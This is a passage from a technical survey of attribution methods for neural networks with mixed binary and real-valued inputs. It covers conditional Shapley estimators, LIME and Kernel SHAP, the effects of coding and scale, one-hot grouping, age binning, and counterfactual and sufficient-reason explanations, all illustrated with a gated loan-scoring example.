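| Independence | 0.009 | 0.079 | 0.218 | 0.352 | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.06 |
| Records weighted by distance | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.154 | 0.242 | 5.91 |
| Trees | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.08 |

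The independence method computes marginal scores, so its growing error measures how far they diverge from conditional scores. It doesn't show that marginal scores are wrong for what they are meant to measure.

The trees are the single most accurate method only at a correlation of 0.9, and the Gaussian method is the most accurate from 0.1 to 0.5. But the experiment is unusually well suited to the Gaussian method. The data started out Gaussian, and the model is linear, so only the average of the replacement values matters and fractional categories don't cause errors. They could cause errors in a network with gates. The trees' clearest advantage here is speed, since they were about 70 times faster than the Gaussian method.

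Redelmeier and colleagues also explained a credit model with 21 continuous and two categorical features. For six features, the independence method gave most applicants a score near 0 and the trees did not. All six are strongly correlated with at least one other feature, and Redelmeier and colleagues suspect that the independence method fails to account for this correlation. But the model may make little use of these features, in which case both sets of scores would be right by their own definitions.

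### Variational autoencoders

The tree method needs a new tree for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2022) replaces the trees with one generative model, made up of three neural networks, that can fill in any set of features.

During training, the method hides a random set of features in each record. A masked encoder turns the remaining features into a probability distribution over a short list of latent numbers, and a full encoder does the same with the complete record. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the hidden features from these numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also pushes the masked encoder's distribution towards the full encoder's. To explain a prediction, the method drops the full encoder, draws latent numbers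 from the masked encoder's distribution and uses the decoder to fill in the missing features. For a categorical feature, the decoder gives a probability for each option and the method draws one of them, so the explained network never receives a fraction of a category.

Olsen and colleagues repeated the mixed experiment with two categorical and two real-valued features, again with a linear model. With 1,000 training records, the average errors were:

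| Method | Correlation 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.029 | 0.081 | 0.220 | 0.354 | 0.562 | 0.648 |
| Trees | 0.032 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Autoencoder | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.067 | 0.063 |

The autoencoder was more accurate than the trees at correlations of 0.3 and above. With only 100 records, both methods had errors of about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.9, and the trees were sometimes better. Calculating the true values for these small experiments took 244 days of processor time.

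For larger experiments, Olsen and colleagues used a criterion that doesn't require the true values. It is the average of

$$\bigl(f(x) - \hat v(S, x)\bigr)^2$$

over sets and records, where $\hat v$ is the estimate of $v$. The conditional average is the best possible prediction of the output from the kept features, so a lower number means a better estimate. Nobody knows the lowest achievable number for a real data set, which means that the criterion can rank methods but can't show how accurate they are. Errors in $v$ may also cancel in the Shapley formula.

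One of the larger experiments had 50 binary and 50 real-valued features and used 1,000 sampled sets. At a correlation of 0.9, the criterion was 13.3 for the method that assumes independence, 3.7 for the trees and 4.4 for the basic autoencoder. A version of the autoencoder trained only on the sampled sets scored 2.9 and took 276 minutes to explain 500 predictions, compared with 2,385 minutes for the trees.

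Olsen and colleagues also tested models with interactions, but only on continuous features. All their simulations with mixed features used linear models, so the results provide little direct evidence about networks in which a binary input gates a real-valued one.

### Regression and tabular foundation models

Regression can also estimate $v(S)$. One computes the network's output for every training record, then fits a second model to predict this output from the features in $S$ alone. The second model's prediction for the applicant is the estimate of $v(S)$. The network evaluates only real records, so its behavior on other inputs can't affect the scores. Regression suits mixed inputs because any regression method that accepts categories will work. The software of Jullum and colleagues includes this approach alongside the trees and the autoencoder, whereas most other packages compute only marginal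 scores.

Fitting a separate model for every set of features is slow. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) therefore uses TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a whole training table as input and makes predictions for new rows without further training.

Two of their real data sets have mixed features. The Abalone data set records the sex and seven physical measurements of sea snails, and the model predicts their age. TabPFN improved on the autoencoder, the best earlier method, by 3.3% on the criterion above. It took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, though it ran on a graphics processor and the autoencoder did not. On the Adult data set, which has 14 features and therefore 16,384 feature sets, regression with decision trees was slightly more accurate than TabPFN but took 35 days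 instead of three. The model being explained also consisted of decision trees. Olsen and Christensen recommend a regression method that resembles the model being explained, which for a neural network would usually mean a smooth one.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) develops a foundation model meant to estimate feature importance without access to the explained model. Such an estimator can't distinguish between two networks that behave identically on the data, even if one ignores a feature that the other uses, so its scores can at best be true to the data.

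### LIME and binned features

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces features at random and fits a linear model to the results. For tabular data, it usually divides each real-valued feature into bins at its quartiles and represents it by a binary indicator, which is 1 if the random value falls in the same bin as the applicant's and 0 otherwise. For a categorical feature, the indicator is 1 if the random value equals the applicant's. LIME then fits a linear regression on these indicators, giving more weight to random inputs that resemble the applicant's, and uses the coefficients as scores.

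This puts binary and real-valued features on the same footing, but it loses the slope of the real-valued ones. In the gated example, suppose that half of all applicants are verified, incomes are spread evenly, and all random inputs have equal weight. For a verified applicant, $b$ scores 0.5. The score for $r$ is half the difference between the average income inside the applicant's bin and the average outside it:

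| Income | Score for $r$ |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.083 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 |

LIME gives verified applicants with incomes of 0.76 and 1 identical scores, even though their outputs differ by 0.24. The score changes sign between incomes of 0.49 and 0.51, although the output rises by only 0.02. A negative score means that applicants in that income bin have lower outputs on average than those in other bins, not that a higher income would lower the output. Because LIME usually samples each feature separately, it also creates impossible combinations, such as a non-smoker who smokes twenty cigarettes a day.

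Kernel SHAP fits a similar regression without bins. Each indicator is 1 if the feature keeps its exact value and 0 if the method replaces it. The weight of a set $S$ is

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features. With these weights and all possible sets, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For many features, the method samples sets instead. Jullum and colleagues report that sampling each set together with its complement and correcting the weights achieves the same accuracy with 5% to 50% as many sets.

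### Discrete blocks as players

Removal suits binary inputs, while gradients are meaningful for real-valued ones and take little compute. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin recommend combining the two. They consider banks that need to explain why two runs of a loss forecast differ. Some changes between runs are continuous, such as a different unemployment path. Others are discrete, such as a new version of the model's code, and a point halfway between two versions has no meaning.

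Mei and Lin treat each block of inputs as a player in a Shapley game, with the first run as the baseline. For $k$ blocks, this takes $2^k - 2$ runs beyond the two that already exist, or 30 for five blocks. If the inputs form natural groups, one can use the *Owen value*, which averages only over orders that finish one group before starting the next. For $m$ groups with $k_g$ inputs in group $g$, the number of different runs is at most

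$$2^m + 2^{m-1}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\left(2^{k_g} - 2\right)$$

For 20 inputs in five groups of four, computing the Owen value requires evaluating 1,152 subsets of inputs, compared with 1,048,576 for the ordinary Shapley value. The scores within each group add up to the Shapley value the group would get if it were treated as a single input.

The Owen value is a different way of dividing the credit, not a faster way of computing the Shapley value. If a network outputs $x_1 x_2 x_3$ for three binary inputs that all change from 0 to 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a group, the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because $x_3$ comes last in half of the permitted orders. Mei and Lin therefore advise choosing the groups before looking at the results.

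Grouping doesn't prevent impossible combinations either, because the method still switches the members of a group one at a time. Smoking status and cigarettes per day have to be a single player so that the method always switches them together.

Mei and Lin suggest that gradients divide the credit among continuous inputs while discrete blocks remain players, but they give no formula for the combination and don't test it. One way to carry it out is to make all the real-valued inputs together one more player. Whenever this player moves, the discrete blocks stay fixed at valid values, and integrated gradients divide the resulting change in output among the real-valued inputs. With $k$ discrete blocks in the set $B$, the score of real-valued input $i$ is

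$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq B} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|)!}{(k+1)!}\;\mathrm{IG}_i^{S}$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i^{S}$ is its integrated gradient when the blocks in $S$ have switched and the others have not. The scores satisfy completeness, and in the gated example $b$ and $r$ each get 1/2 for every $M$. The calculation requires $2^{k+1}$ outputs and $2^k$ integrals. With five blocks and 50 steps per integral, that is 64 outputs and 1,600 gradients. For more blocks, one can sample random orders, each of which still accounts for the whole difference in output.

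Treating all the real-valued inputs as one player affects the scores, as grouping does in the Owen value. If the network computes $b\,r_1 r_2$ and all three inputs change from 0 to 1, the hybrid gives 1/2 to $b$ and 1/4 to each real-valued input, whereas the Shapley value of each of the three inputs is 1/3. $b$ would still get 1/2 if the product had a hundred real-valued inputs.

The hybrid also requires every combination of blocks to be meaningful and the network to be differentiable in the real-valued inputs. If a bank's model sorts an amount into buckets, integrated gradients miss the jumps in its output between buckets, so the amount must also be treated as a discrete player.

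## How the coding and scale of an input change its score

People usually read attribution scores as a ranking of inputs by importance. This ranking is hard to interpret for mixed inputs because many scores depend on the unit of a real-valued input and on the numbers that stand for "yes" and "no".

### Units and steps

A gradient has units of output per unit of input. If a network predicts a price from a room's length, switching from metres to centimetres divides the gradient by 100, although every prediction stays the same. In *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, Gelman (2007) gives the example of regressing the logarithm of men's earnings on height, where the slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles.

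A binary input can only change from one value to the other. In the linear model $2b + 3r$, changing the binary input $b$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2. If $r$ is income in units of \$100,000, its gradient is 3, so it ranks above $b$, whose gradient is 2. If income is measured in dollars instead, its gradient falls to 0.00003 and $b$ ranks far above it. The model is the same in both cases, but the first ranking compares the change in $b$ with an extra \$100,000 of income, and the second compares it with an extra dollar.

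Some methods rescale the scores of numeric and categorical features so that both can be ranked together. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) scores numeric features by the magnitude of gradient times input, and categorical features by attention weights, which determine how strongly a transformer draws on each feature. It normalises the two sets of scores separately and averages them into one ranking. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the input's unit from the numeric scores. But normalising only puts the two sets of scores in the same range, so a categorical feature that ranks above a numeric one does not necessarily have a larger effect on the output.

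### Standardising

A more common remedy is to multiply each gradient by the standard deviation of its input, which gives the change in output per standard deviation. Dividing the inputs by their standard deviations before training has the same effect on the units. Merz, Richman and colleagues (2021) do this in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles*, for a network that predicts the share of bike rentals by casual users. They standardise both continuous inputs, such as temperature, and binary ones, such as "working day", so that the gradients have similar ranges and training is more efficient.

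If a share $p$ of a binary input's values are ones, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table shows the result for the model $f = 2b$, where flipping $b$ always changes the output by 2.

| Share of ones | Standard deviation | Standardised gradient | Standard deviations in one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 |

A bit that equals 1 in 1% of cases therefore has a standardised gradient of about a tenth of its raw gradient. This scaling is appropriate for measuring how much the output varies across the population. In a linear model with independent inputs, the square of an input's standardised gradient is the variance that the input contributes, and a rare bit contributes little. But for an applicant who wants to know how a rare mark on their record affected their own score, the relevant number is the change of 2 that the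 mark made.

Standardised scores also depend on the data set. Two banks could use the same network and get different scores for the same applicant because their customers differ. Gelman cites a similar, older objection that changing an input's range changes its rescaled coefficient even when the model is the same.

Gelman proposes dividing numeric inputs by two standard deviations and leaving binary inputs as they are. A binary input that is 0 and 1 equally often has a standard deviation of 0.5, so flipping it changes it by two standard deviations. After the division, a one-unit change in a numeric input also covers two standard deviations, for example from one below its mean to one above.

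Rescaling real-valued inputs by two standard deviations can change how inputs rank. Gelman used 1992 survey data to fit a regression predicting Americans' party identification, measured on a seven-point scale. In the original units, the coefficient was −0.98 for being African American and 0.49 for a one-point difference in the parents' party identification. Two standard deviations of the parents' score are 3.4 points, so its rescaled coefficient was 1.66, well above the 0.98 magnitude of the coefficient for being African American.

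The match between the two kinds of input is exact only for evenly split bits. Gelman points out that two standard deviations of a 90%/10% bit come to 0.6, so a full flip from 0 to 1 is a larger step than the two standard deviations the rule uses for a numeric input. Suppose one person in a hundred smokes, and nearly all smokers smoke about twenty cigarettes a day. The yes/no field for smoking and the scaled number of cigarettes are then almost the same column of zeros and ones. Two standard deviations of the scaled number are about 0.2, so if the network has the same slope in both inputs, the rule gives the yes/no field about five times the score of the number.

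Rescaling also doesn't correct a misleading gradient. In the gated example, $F(b, r) = \mathrm{ReLU}(r + Mb - M)$, the gradient for $b$ at an open gate is still $M$. For nonlinear models, Gelman recommends evaluating the model at one standard deviation below and above the input's mean. If incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these points are 0.21 and 0.79, and moving from the lower to the higher raises a verified applicant's output by 0.58. Verifying an applicant with the average income raises it by 0.5. Both numbers are actual changes in output, so they are comparable.

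### Forward marginal effects

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, make finite steps the general method. Statisticians use the term marginal effect both for a derivative and for the change in a prediction after a change in a feature. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend abandoning the derivative, because people read it as the effect of a one-unit change and for a curved function that reading can be badly wrong. The forward marginal effect of feature $j$ is

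$$\mathrm{fME}_j(x, h) = f(x_j + h,\, x_{-j}) - f(x)$$

where $h$ is a step that the user chooses and $x_{-j}$ stands for the other features. There is no division by $h$, so the result is in units of output. Gelman and Pardoe, in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, by contrast, average the difference in output per unit difference in an input, which brings the unit back for real-valued inputs.

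For a categorical feature, the user chooses a reference category $c$, and the effect is

$$f(c,\, x_{-j}) - f(x)$$

for everyone whose category is not already $c$. For a yes/no field this is the flip effect, except that the sign now depends on the direction of the switch. An older definition compares the reference category with each other category in turn, whatever the person's own category is. In Scholbeck and colleagues' version, one of the two predictions is always for the person's real record.

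In the gated example with $r = 0.5$, increasing a verified applicant's income by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output, and removing verification subtracts 0.5. For an unverified applicant, the same income increase adds nothing, and gaining verification adds 0.5. The gradients for the unverified applicant were both 0.

Changing an input's unit no longer matters, as long as the step changes with it. The effect of gaining a kilogram requires a step of 1 if the data are in kilograms and 1,000 if they are in grams. But the ranking of inputs now depends on the step. In the model $2b + 3r$, raising $r$ by 0.5 adds 1.5 to the output, less than the 2 added by changing $b$ from 0 to 1, while raising $r$ by 0.8 adds 2.4. Scholbeck and colleagues mention one standard deviation or a percentage of the interquartile range as possible steps, and say that the choice should depend on the question. A refused applicant,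 for example, could use the largest raise they might realistically get.

A large step can move an input outside the region covered by the data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on inputs between −5 and 5 and took steps of 1. For starting points above 4, the steps ended outside the training range and the effects became erratic. They suggest shortening the step until it stays within the data. A binary input's step can't be shortened, because it always goes from one value to the other. It may be better to change several features together, which the method allows. For example, switching a smoker to "non-smoker" and setting their cigarettes per day to zero in a single step gives one effect for a combination that occurs in the data.

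A finite step doesn't show what happens along the way. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure, modelled on the $R^2$ of a regression:

$$1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(f(\gamma(t)) - g(t)\bigr)^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 \bigl(f(\gamma(t)) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2\,dt}$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the step, $g$ is the straight line between the two predictions, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction along the step. A value of 1 means that half the step would have half the effect. The measure is informative only for real-valued steps, because for a binary input it would depend on outputs at fractional values, and therefore on $M$.

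Averaging effects over a data set can hide them, because positive and negative effects cancel. Scholbeck and colleagues instead use a decision tree to find groups of people with similar effects. In the gated example, such a tree could separate verified from unverified applicants, because the income step changes the prediction only for the first group. *fmeffects* (Löwe, 2023) is software that does these calculations using only a trained model and a data set.

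Like flip effects, forward effects do not satisfy completeness. They are suited to measuring what happens when an input changes, but explaining where an output came from still requires a baseline, and the coding affects baseline attributions in a different way.

### Where zero lies

Gradient times input has an implicit baseline of zero, so its scores depend on which value is coded as zero. Under 0/1 coding, every absent bit scores 0, however much the network depends on it. For example, all of a chess network's empty squares score 0, as do three of the four options in the employment field.

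Now code the same field as −1 for "no" and +1 for "yes". The new coordinate is $c = 2b - 1$, and the model $f = 2b$ becomes $f = c + 1$. The slope falls from 2 to 1, every prediction stays the same, and the scores are as follows:

| Coding | Gradient times input for "no" | Gradient times input for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1/+1 | −1 | 1 |

The gap between "no" and "yes" is 2 in both rows, but the point of comparison differs. In the first row, zero means "no", which gives an output of 0. In the second, zero is halfway between "no" and "yes" and gives an output of 1, so the output for "no" is 1 lower and the output for "yes" is 1 higher.

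Standardised inputs have their zero at the mean. For a bit that is 1 in 1% of cases, $f = 2b$ then gives scores of −0.02 for "no" and 1.98 for "yes". For this linear model, these are also the marginal Shapley values. Merz and colleagues instead use as their zero point the reference input from which a second-order Taylor approximation best fits the network's outputs at 99 different levels. Their gradient descent search doesn't restrict a yes/no field to its two values, so the field's reference value can be a fraction.

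*InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that baselines are easy to misuse with categorical inputs, and suggests that people unfamiliar with Boolean functions use −1/+1 or one-hot coding instead of 0/1. With −1/+1 coding, it is at least clear that a zero baseline isn't one of the answers. One-hot coding doesn't determine the score, however. With one column for "no" and one for "yes", the model can have weights of 0 and 2, or weights of −1 and 1 with a constant term of 1. The outputs match, but gradient times input for "no" is 0 in the first case and −1 in the second. The scores differ because an amount can be moved from both weights to the constant term without changing the output, and the mean correction removes the effect of such shifts from one-hot gradients.

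#### The input-shift experiments

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration of this problem in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and made a second network by adjusting the constant terms in the first layer to compensate. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit.

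The plain gradients were identical for the two networks, since the shift does not change the slopes. Gradient times input gave different maps. Integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros also gave different maps, because the zero image is black in the first coding and white in the second. When the baseline was set to the lowest pixel value in each data set, which is black in both, integrated gradients gave identical maps.

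Kindermans and colleagues then showed that this version can fail too. They added a checkered pattern to every image, rather than subtracting the same number everywhere, and again adjusted the constant terms. A uniform image of the lowest pixel value no longer corresponded to the original black image, and the pattern showed up in the attribution maps. They also found a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear as the explanation of a digit but was small enough to leave the digit visible. They concluded that attribution methods should satisfy *input invariance*, meaning that a change to the input that doesn't affect the model should not affect the scores.

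When the coding of an input changes, its baseline must change with it. If one converts a feature $x_i$ to $cx_i + d$, converts the baseline in the same way and adjusts the model to match, the scores should stay the same. For example, a temperature should have the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property *affine scale invariance*. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved that the rules behind integrated gradients and the Shapley value have it. For integrated gradients, the conversion multiplies the distance from the baseline by $c$ and divides the slope by $c$, so the two changes cancel. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), integrated gradients is the only method with this property among those that follow a single steadily rising or falling path and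 treat interchangeable features alike.

In the model $f = 2b$, an applicant with "no" scores 0 against a baseline of "no" and −2 against a baseline of "yes", in either coding. The checkered pattern is likewise harmless if one also adds it to the black baseline, because the difference between image and baseline stays the same. The experiments therefore show that one has to choose a baseline by its meaning, such as "black" or "unverified", and then translate it into numbers, but they do not show which meaning to choose.

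| Score | Moving the zero point | Changing the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | same | changes |
| Gradient times input | changes | same |
| Flip effect, or a forward step with converted $h$ | same | same |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley value with converted baseline | same | same |

Going from 0/1 to −1/+1 both moves the zero point and changes the unit, so it alters the first two scores.

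A bit has only two values, so on valid inputs any recoding only changes its unit and zero point. A real-valued input can also be recoded nonlinearly, for example by taking the logarithm of income, and this does affect integrated gradients. For the network $br^2$, integrated gradients gives 1/3 to $b$ and 2/3 to $r$ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the input is recorded as $u = r^2$ instead, the network computes $bu$ and the scores are 1/2 each. The Shapley values are 1/2 each under both codings. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves that conditional Shapley values also stay the same under any smooth, invertible recoding of a feature.

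### Whole groups and single columns

That result requires the number of features to stay the same. One-hot coding increases that number, and many people score the columns separately and add up the results. Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum generally differs from the score of the original feature. The correct calculation adds the whole group $C$ at once, as a single player:

$$\phi_C = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus C} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |C| - |S|)!}{(n - |C| + 1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup C) - v(S)\bigr]$$

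Suppose that the gate in the gated example has two columns, "open" and "closed", and that the network is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r + M x_{\text{open}} - M x_{\text{closed}} - M)$$

As before, the model outputs the income $r$ if the gate is open and 0 otherwise. Half of all gates are open, and incomes are spread evenly and independent of the gate. The input to explain has an open gate and $r = 1$. The average output is 1/4. Fixing either the gate or the income at its value in this input raises the average to 1/2, and fixing both raises it to 1. With the gate as one player, the gate and income score 3/8 each, as in the earlier marginal calculation.

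Coding the gate as two columns makes three players, the two columns and income. In the conditional version, either column determines the other, so whichever comes first gets credit for the gate's full effect. Income adds 1/4 in the third of the orders where it precedes both columns and 1/2 in the rest, which averages to 5/12.

When the marginal version keeps "open" and draws "closed" from the data, the gate is both open and closed in half of the draws, and the network then outputs 0. Income therefore adds only 1/4 if it comes after one column, and 1/2 if it comes after both. Its average over all orderings is 1/3.

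| How the gate enters | Gate (sum) | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player, either version | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Two columns, conditional | 1/3 | 5/12 | 3/4 |
| Two columns, marginal | 5/12 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Completeness holds in every row, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. The conditional version never uses an impossible gate, but its sum is still wrong because splitting a feature changes how often the others come before it. The marginal sum also depends on the network's output for impossible gates. Income's score is wrong too, even though its coding never changed.

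Amoukou and colleagues compared the two calculations in a model with one categorical and three continuous features, where they knew the true conditional values. The sum often had a different sign from the true score of the categorical feature. The errors were larger when the coding left out one category as a reference than with full one-hot coding. In an earlier paper, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021), Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün trained a random forest on four categorical features from US census data. Switching from sums to whole groups changed the ranking of the features for 10% of 5,000 people.

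*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also calls adding up the columns' scores "a common misconception" and recommends Owen values, which add up to the group's score. In a linear model with marginal replacement, summing the columns' scores is also correct because no feature's effect depends on the others.

Making the one-hot coding part of the model can also avoid the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this so that the explanation method receives only the original features, such as occupation, and can never select two occupations at once. But if the original features are arbitrary category numbers, averaging several records to get a typical one can produce a category number of 2.5, which the coding step may turn into a row with no occupation.

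### Putting ages into buckets

A coding can also discard information, for example by replacing exact ages with age ranges. The effect on the scores then depends on whether someone retrains the model. Zhu, Qiu and Fu (2024), in *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders*, prove that a network with one-hot inputs can reproduce the first-layer values of a network that uses any other coding of the same categories. The two networks can therefore compute exactly the same function, but training may not find it. In their simulation with four seasons, more data brought the predictions of a one-hot network close to those of a network with the ideal coding, but the season's contributions to the first layer remained different.

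Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied both situations with census data from Virginia in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. They predicted whether someone earned more than \$50,000 using a data set of 46,144 people and eight features, and public health insurance coverage using another of 25,524 people and 16 features. The models were ensembles of decision trees with one-hot coding for all categorical features.

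The first set of experiments varied how age was coded, using either ranges of equal width or ranges with equal numbers of people, with a new model trained each time. On the income data, the rank of age changed by as much as 20 positions for some people. The ranking evidently counts one-hot columns separately, because age could not move 20 positions in a list of eight features. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five positions. With more ranges, age became more important again.

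For race, Hwang and colleagues started with four categories: White, Black, Asian and Other. They then set one category against the rest, or merged the four into two or three groups. Setting one against the rest lowered the average score of race in every case. With Asian against the rest, race was less often the most important feature, but when it was, its average score was higher than with the original four categories. They added up the one-hot scores for race, so some of these changes may come from the number of columns.

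If White and Black applicants are coded as one group, the model can't use the race input to distinguish between them, so its race score should change. These experiments therefore don't show that SHAP's scores are wrong. The model may still discriminate through other features correlated with race, but the race score doesn't measure that.

In the second set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues simulated a company that wants to hide its use of age or race from an auditor. They describe the model as fixed, with only the data for the explanation changed, but their formal statement of the attack has the model trained on the altered data. For one person, replacing exact ages with the medians of 12 ranges lowered the score of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. Ranges chosen by an automated search usually hid age better than ranges of equal width. Between 88.6% and 97.4% of the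 explanations still added up to the original decision. On the insurance data, merging White and Black applicants into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and at least 98% of explanations still matched the decision.

Rounding an input can change its score even when the model stays the same. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, proves that the sampling method Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same scores whether the model rounds every age before using it, or one explains the original model for a person with a rounded age, compared with other people with rounded ages. In the gated example, when half of all applicants are verified, a verified applicant with income $r = 1$ has marginal scores of 3/8 for both verification and income. If incomes below 0.5 are replaced with 0.25 and all others with 0.75, the network receives an income of 0.75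 for this applicant, and the scores become 5/16 for verification and 3/16 for income. The new scores are correct for an applicant with an income of 0.75, but this applicant's income is 1.

Patel measured how large such changes are in practice. He trained a random forest on US census data to predict high incomes, kept it fixed, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its range. He explained the predictions for 120 people. Kernel SHAP and LIME both use random samples, so he compared each change in the score of age with the change from rerunning the same method.

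| Age ranges | SHAP: change relative to a rerun | LIME: change relative to a rerun | Predictions that switched class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

The SHAP scores changed by more than the random variation in every case, even though few decisions changed. LIME's scores responded less, but this is not necessarily a strength, since they varied about five times as much between reruns as SHAP's, after adjusting for scale. LIME also fits a straight line to the original ages, which can smooth over the steps between age ranges. Its constant term can absorb a change in the output that Shapley values have to divide among the features.

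The rankings hardly changed. The median rank correlation between the original and rounded versions never fell below 0.979, and the top three features were typically the same. Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, found moves of 20 positions. The two studies differ in their data, their models and the items they ranked. Patel built the one-hot coding into the model and ranked the 12 original features. Ranking the 106 coded columns instead would have meant 15 entries for occupation alone. In a list of columns, a small change in the score of age can move it past many columns that all belong to one other feature.

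## Counterfactual and logical explanations restricted to valid inputs

Instead of scoring every input, some explanations name a set of inputs that would change a decision or that guarantee it. A *counterfactual explanation* is the smallest valid change to an input that alters the decision. For a refused loan applicant, it might be that the bank would have approved the loan if it had verified their income. A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of features whose current values fix the decision, whatever valid values the other features take. If $D$ is the decision and $x$ the input, a set $S$ is sufficient when

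$$D(x') = D(x) \quad \text{for every valid } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S$$

and it is minimal when dropping any feature from $S$ breaks this condition. A one-hot group counts as one feature.

Both definitions refer only to valid inputs, so in the gated example neither answer depends on $M$.

### Both explanations in the gated example

Suppose that the bank approves a loan if the output of $F(b, r) = \mathrm{ReLU}(r + Mb - M)$ is at least 0.5. For the applicant (1, 0.8) the output is 0.8, so the bank approves. Two minimal changes would reverse this:

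- switching $b$ to 0, which lowers the output to 0
- lowering $r$ to just under 0.5, a fall of slightly more than 0.3

There is only one sufficient reason, which is $b = 1$ and $r = 0.8$ together. Verification alone doesn't guarantee approval because the income could be 0.2, and an income of 0.8 doesn't guarantee it because $b$ could be 0. Other applicants have different answers:

| Applicant $(b, r)$ | Decision | Minimal sets of features to change | Sufficient reasons |
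|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | approved | $\{b\}$ or $\{r\}$ | $\{b, r\}$ |
| (0, 0.8) | refused | $\{b\}$ | $\{b\}$ |
| (1, 0.3) | refused | $\{r\}$ | $\{r\}$ |
| (0, 0.3) | refused | $\{b, r\}$ | $\{b\}$ or $\{r\}$ |

The last two columns determine each other. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) explains that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal set of changes, and vice versa.

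A search that allowed fractional values of $b$ would give a different counterfactual for (1, 0.8). With $r$ held at 0.8, the output falls below 0.5 once $b$ drops below $1 - 0.3/M$, which is 0.7 for $M = 1$ and 0.9997 for $M = 1000$. Neither is a valid value of $b$, because an applicant is either verified or not. A search over mixed inputs must therefore keep the binary inputs valid while still using the tools that work for real-valued ones.

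### Relaxing the one-hot groups

CADEX, the method of Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, follows the gradient through invalid inputs but returns only valid ones:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss between the network's output and the desired decision. Discard directions that make no sense, such as a lower age.
2. Keep only the few columns with the largest gradients, and hold the rest fixed throughout.
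3. Take a gradient step, letting one-hot columns take fractional values.
4. In each one-hot group, find the second-largest value. If it is above a threshold (0.2 in the experiments), set that column to 1 and the others to 0.
5. Make a copy in which the largest value in each group becomes 1 and the others 0, and round whole-number features. If the network gives the copy the desired decision, return it. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

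Any counterfactual the search returns is a valid encoding that changes the decision. But it may not be the nearest one, and the search can fail even when a counterfactual exists. Each step needs only a forward and a backward pass, so the computation per step grows no faster than the computation needed to run the network.

The search can fail in the gated example. For the refused applicant (0, 0.8), both gradients are 0, so the search never moves, although flipping the gate alone would get the loan approved. For the approved applicant (1, 0.8), success can depend on $M$. Suppose the gate has two columns, "open" and "closed", the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - M x_{\text{closed}})$, and only one column may change. If $M$ is above 1, the search selects "closed" and raises it from 0. When "closed" reaches $0.8/M$, the ReLU's output and gradient become 0. If $M$ is above 4, this happens before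 the column reaches 0.2, so the search stalls unless the optimiser's momentum carries it further.

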